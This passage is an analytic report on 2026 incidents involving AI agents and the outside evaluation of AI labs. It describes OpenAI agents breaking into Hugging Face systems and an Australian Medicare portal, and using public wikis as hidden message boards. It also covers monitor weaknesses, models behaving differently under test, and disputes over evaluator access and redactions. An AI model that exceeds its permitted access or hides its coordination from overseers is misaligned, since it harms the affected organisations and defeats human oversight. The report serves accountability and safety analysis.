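METR nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought the investigators in during its own inquiry, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers in some depth. It also invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete. These return invitations are the best evidence of good faith, because OpenAI could have let the investigators publish after the first visit, when they knew much less.

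METR did not take payment for the work, but it needs AI companies to keep inviting it. It acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders had affected some judgments during writing and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can't tell how much this softened the report.

The inquiry set a better precedent for access than for scope. The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning, so its members could correct the account of the agents' motives. They could not interview the responders who let the test continue on June 27, although those interviews might have done more to prevent another incident. Cotra wrote afterward that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

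### What came out in the autumn

OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, left out what data the agents had accessed and how long they had been inside Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company then reviewed its earlier tests and training runs and found more incidents. CTech, an Israeli news site, relayed a Reuters report that these included other cases of agents getting past their limits. One source said none of those agents were believed to have left OpenAI's own network.

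In September, outside researchers published evidence that other OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May, and had used it as another message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. OpenAI said it had considered the case "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

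Reuters, drawing on the work of six independent investigators, later reported that agents had used ten more websites in this way. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes this activity as closer to spam than hacking. Outsiders could find it without access to OpenAI's models or logs because the agents had left their messages in public, but they could not have found the board inside OpenAI this way.

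In a more serious case, on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released in parliament to reconstruct who knew about the breach and when.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
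| Before OpenAI told the Australian agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Before the prime minister's office heard | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an email address meant for tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. It then took several more days to confirm the flaw and pass the news up through the government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

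OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to give the agency a full account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. Kobie (2026) reported the government's anger in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on October 6 it sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

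### Secrecy, coordination or too much data?

Poor coordination best explains why OpenAI did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security tools flagged the suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but staff failed to convey the significance of this evidence to the people making decisions, as the Soviet nuclear industry had failed to do with Chernobyl's operators. Neither the volume of data nor secrecy toward outsiders was the main obstacle, since the tools had already picked out the activity and OpenAI's own staff had the evidence.

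Secrecy inside the company may have made this harder. Only a small number of employees used the main model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A responder who knew about that training might have found an improvised message board much more alarming. OpenAI has compartmentalized other projects, but its report does not cover what the responders knew about this model.

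The volume of data better explains why OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. The company found the breach during a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, far too many for people to read. But the volume was a problem partly because OpenAI had not set up enough automated monitoring. It already used AI systems to read the reasoning of agents that wrote code for its staff, but paid less attention to agents in research tests.

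OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But it is easier to design a monitor to catch an incident that has already happened than to catch a future one.

Secrecy mattered most after OpenAI had found the problems. It knew about the German wiki and chose not to tell the public. It also knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Wanting to finish the investigation is an understandable reason to delay a full report, but OpenAI could still have sent a short warning sooner.

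OpenAI had acted much faster on an ordinary software flaw. On July 6, the day after responders found that agents had taken over the server, it told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have practiced coordinated disclosure for years, so they know whom to tell and roughly what to say. OpenAI argued in September that the industry needed similar standards for misbehavior by AI agents. Clearer rules would help with a case like the wiki, where nobody had broken into anything, but OpenAI hardly needed them to recognize that a government should be told about a break-in.

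Earlier disclosure could also have helped other developers. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too. If OpenAI had described the board its staff saw in late May, those companies would have had a reason to look for the same behavior in their own tests. But the OpenAI employees who knew about the board in May and June did not treat it as an emergency, so a rule requiring companies to report only serious incidents would probably not have produced a warning before July 11.

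## Outside evaluators inside the labs, autumn 2026

The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI, weeks after the attack. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders in more routinely as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. These evaluators see some of the company's secrets, agree to keep them, and publish their conclusions. If this works, a company can add reviewers without revealing much to rivals or thieves.

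Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Such tests come too late to catch harm a model does while the company is using it internally, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. They also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. And a model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the argument, but the intrusion supports the first two points. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that the public had never used, and staff missed the early warnings.

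### From pledges to contracts

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic also committed to stronger outside assessment, and Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies made a similar but vaguer commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

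Within a week, outside experts replied with a letter listing their conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that the scheme might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

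Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, which has experienced an attack by an AI agent. OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

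Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment but still depends on companies' invitations, and it has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. Pooled funding would solve the problem of payment but not of access, because companies would still decide which evaluators to let in.

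### What the evaluators agreed to

The table compares a METR assessment at Anthropic, which began before the October announcement, with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six people | OpenAI must approve each person |
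| Models | Test scores of unreleased models, but no use of the models | Selected public and unreleased models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Other access | Data on training, computing, staff numbers and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | Training data, test results, monitoring records and approved employees | Selected safety tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
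| Who can redact | Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request cuts to trade secrets and other nonpublic information |
| What evaluators can reveal about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

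METR's assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, compared with less than four for the August inquiry's three members. Apollo's six people would put in about 100 person-weeks if they all worked full time. But even six people is a small group compared with the hundreds who attacked Anthropic's classifiers. Embedding adds a few reviewers with a great deal of access, so it matters a lot who they are and what they can see.

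Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will read the models' private reasoning and can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If it finds that one of these models deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. But the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. That should make it harder for a manager to suppress a finding.

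METR's autumn assessment included unreleased Anthropic models in its published trends, so it showed progress that outsiders can't see from product launches. METR did not ask to use those models. Earlier in the year, it had used companies' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, without any promise of employee-like access. Readers therefore can't judge how deep an assessment goes from the label "employee-like access" alone.

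*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's other two agreements. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

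### Is it employee-like access?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators without being forced to, but concluded that the agreements did not fulfill Altman's pledge. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were particularly concerned about evaluators' limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". The August inquiry supports her point, since its members could not interview the responders who had missed the warnings.

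Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule could stop an evaluator from collecting trade secrets unrelated to safety, but it also means an employee with an awkward concern can't raise it privately with Apollo.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable, since one engineer's impression of a training run may be wrong. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly.

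OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the company was opening up some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

By December 4 the dispute involved one of the evaluators, Apollo. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had called its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report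 for a reassuring one.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

The main result published that autumn came from METR's work at Anthropic. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a company may have less time to find flaws in each model before the next one arrives. METR therefore tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

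METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main estimates, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress (earlier period = 1) |
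|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

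AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim, which covered only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Progress on open-ended work may be slower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators did not all agree.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have added roughly 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

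In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may have to wait days for a training run. An outside assessment is useful because someone who only asked employees how much AI was helping would have got a very misleading answer.

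### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

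That reason is stronger here than it would be in most industries. The assessment was about the danger of AI research moving too fast, and a description of how Anthropic had sped up its own research might help others do the same. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. That commercial interest made Anthropic badly placed to judge whether safety required the redactions, and nobody independent decided which ones were necessary.

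Readers can roughly check the headline figure despite the redactions, because the published AECI analysis gives a range close to METR's overall judgment. They can't do the same for the 80% share, because some of the evidence for it remains secret. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic also influenced the scope. Halfway through, it withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can withdraw a check can keep information out of a report without redacting anything. Readers know about this withdrawal only because METR disclosed it.

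### What the August report left out

METR's access exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. According to Brinsa, in the public version of its August report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

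METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Its difference of 0.03 from two is meaningless given such large uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out the uncertainty that would have worried readers most.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, they advanced as much in those 113 days as they previously would have in about seven months.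 A correction this late can improve the next report but can do little about decisions the company has already made.

Anthropic gave METR the private version, and in September Amodei publicly named faster progress as the first of two concerns that had persuaded him to call for a slowdown. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the company was trying to conceal the acceleration. Still, the case resembles the Soviet letter about Chernobyl's control rods in that each organization shared its finding in words that made the danger sound more remote than its own experts believed.

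METR had found errors in Anthropic's earlier work, too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR did that review with some nonpublic material but without an embedded team, which shows that a careful outsider can catch weak reasoning without working inside the company, provided the company shares the documents.

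Embedded evaluators have also found more concrete flaws. Bot Mutiny mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with GPT-5.5.

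### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for considerable control over evaluators' reports while publicly promising them independence. Stan (2026) adds in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

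Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and if it made large cuts, evaluators could say so.

The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. That could happen without bad faith, because people who have learned that a training method works can't forget it when they change jobs. People do move between these organizations. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who didn't have the same conflict to check that person's work.

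The companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions, and both could weaken the review. One is for company staff to watch the evaluators as they work, which might make employees less candid with the evaluators. The other is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but an evaluator who has just seen a flaw at one company is most likely to recognize it at the next. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks that beat one developer's model also worked on other developers' models.

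Evaluators often need the very information that a company considers valuable to judge a model's risk. In the assessment of Anthropic, for example, nobody could assess the speed-up well without data on how quickly the company's methods were improving, which would interest any competitor. Evaluators can therefore publish a verdict but not always the reasons for it.

Evaluators' terms have improved somewhat over the year. For METR's report on early 2026, each company approved what nonpublic information METR could disclose. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, although METR approved the final text. In the November assessment, METR alone controlled its conclusions and could point out where redactions mattered. Anthropic could not veto METR's reports, as Boero reported, but a company that can remove most of the evidence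 can still make a report less persuasive.

One remedy would be to let someone other than the company rule on disputed redactions. That person would need to see everything, just as the panel of cleared officers proposed in the Holloway report would have seen secret military plans. Sending Transluce's unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's committee is a step in this direction, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's parent organization, and the agreement does not make it responsible for telling the public what it reads.

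### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

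Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking the trust essential to its work.

The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. *The Information* had published an article on the subject on September 1.

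Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini that all three had shown a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That conflicts with what Korbak says the company told him. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people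 who misuse confidential information, whatever team they work on.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that current staff had become "afraid to speak". An employee who sees a colleague lose a job after working closely with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three by publishing clear rules on what employees can share with evaluators. The rule that Apollo must tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it probably increases the fear.

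The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and the two signed a new agreement six weeks later. The warning about access is harder to judge, because OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman promised but nothing public shows the dismissals were the reason.

### What the law requires

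Most of this access is voluntary. Reuters reported in October that independent reviews still lacked agreed standards and legislation, and some experts feared that companies could therefore dictate how outsiders examined them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for new laws and listed steps Anthropic had taken toward them on its own.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its terms are close to California's, and it is planned to take effect in January 2027.

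The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or the company can't find anyone suitable.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish these employees for reporting a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report, so an OpenAI employee who takes a concern to Apollo or METR may have less legal protection than one who takes it to the government.
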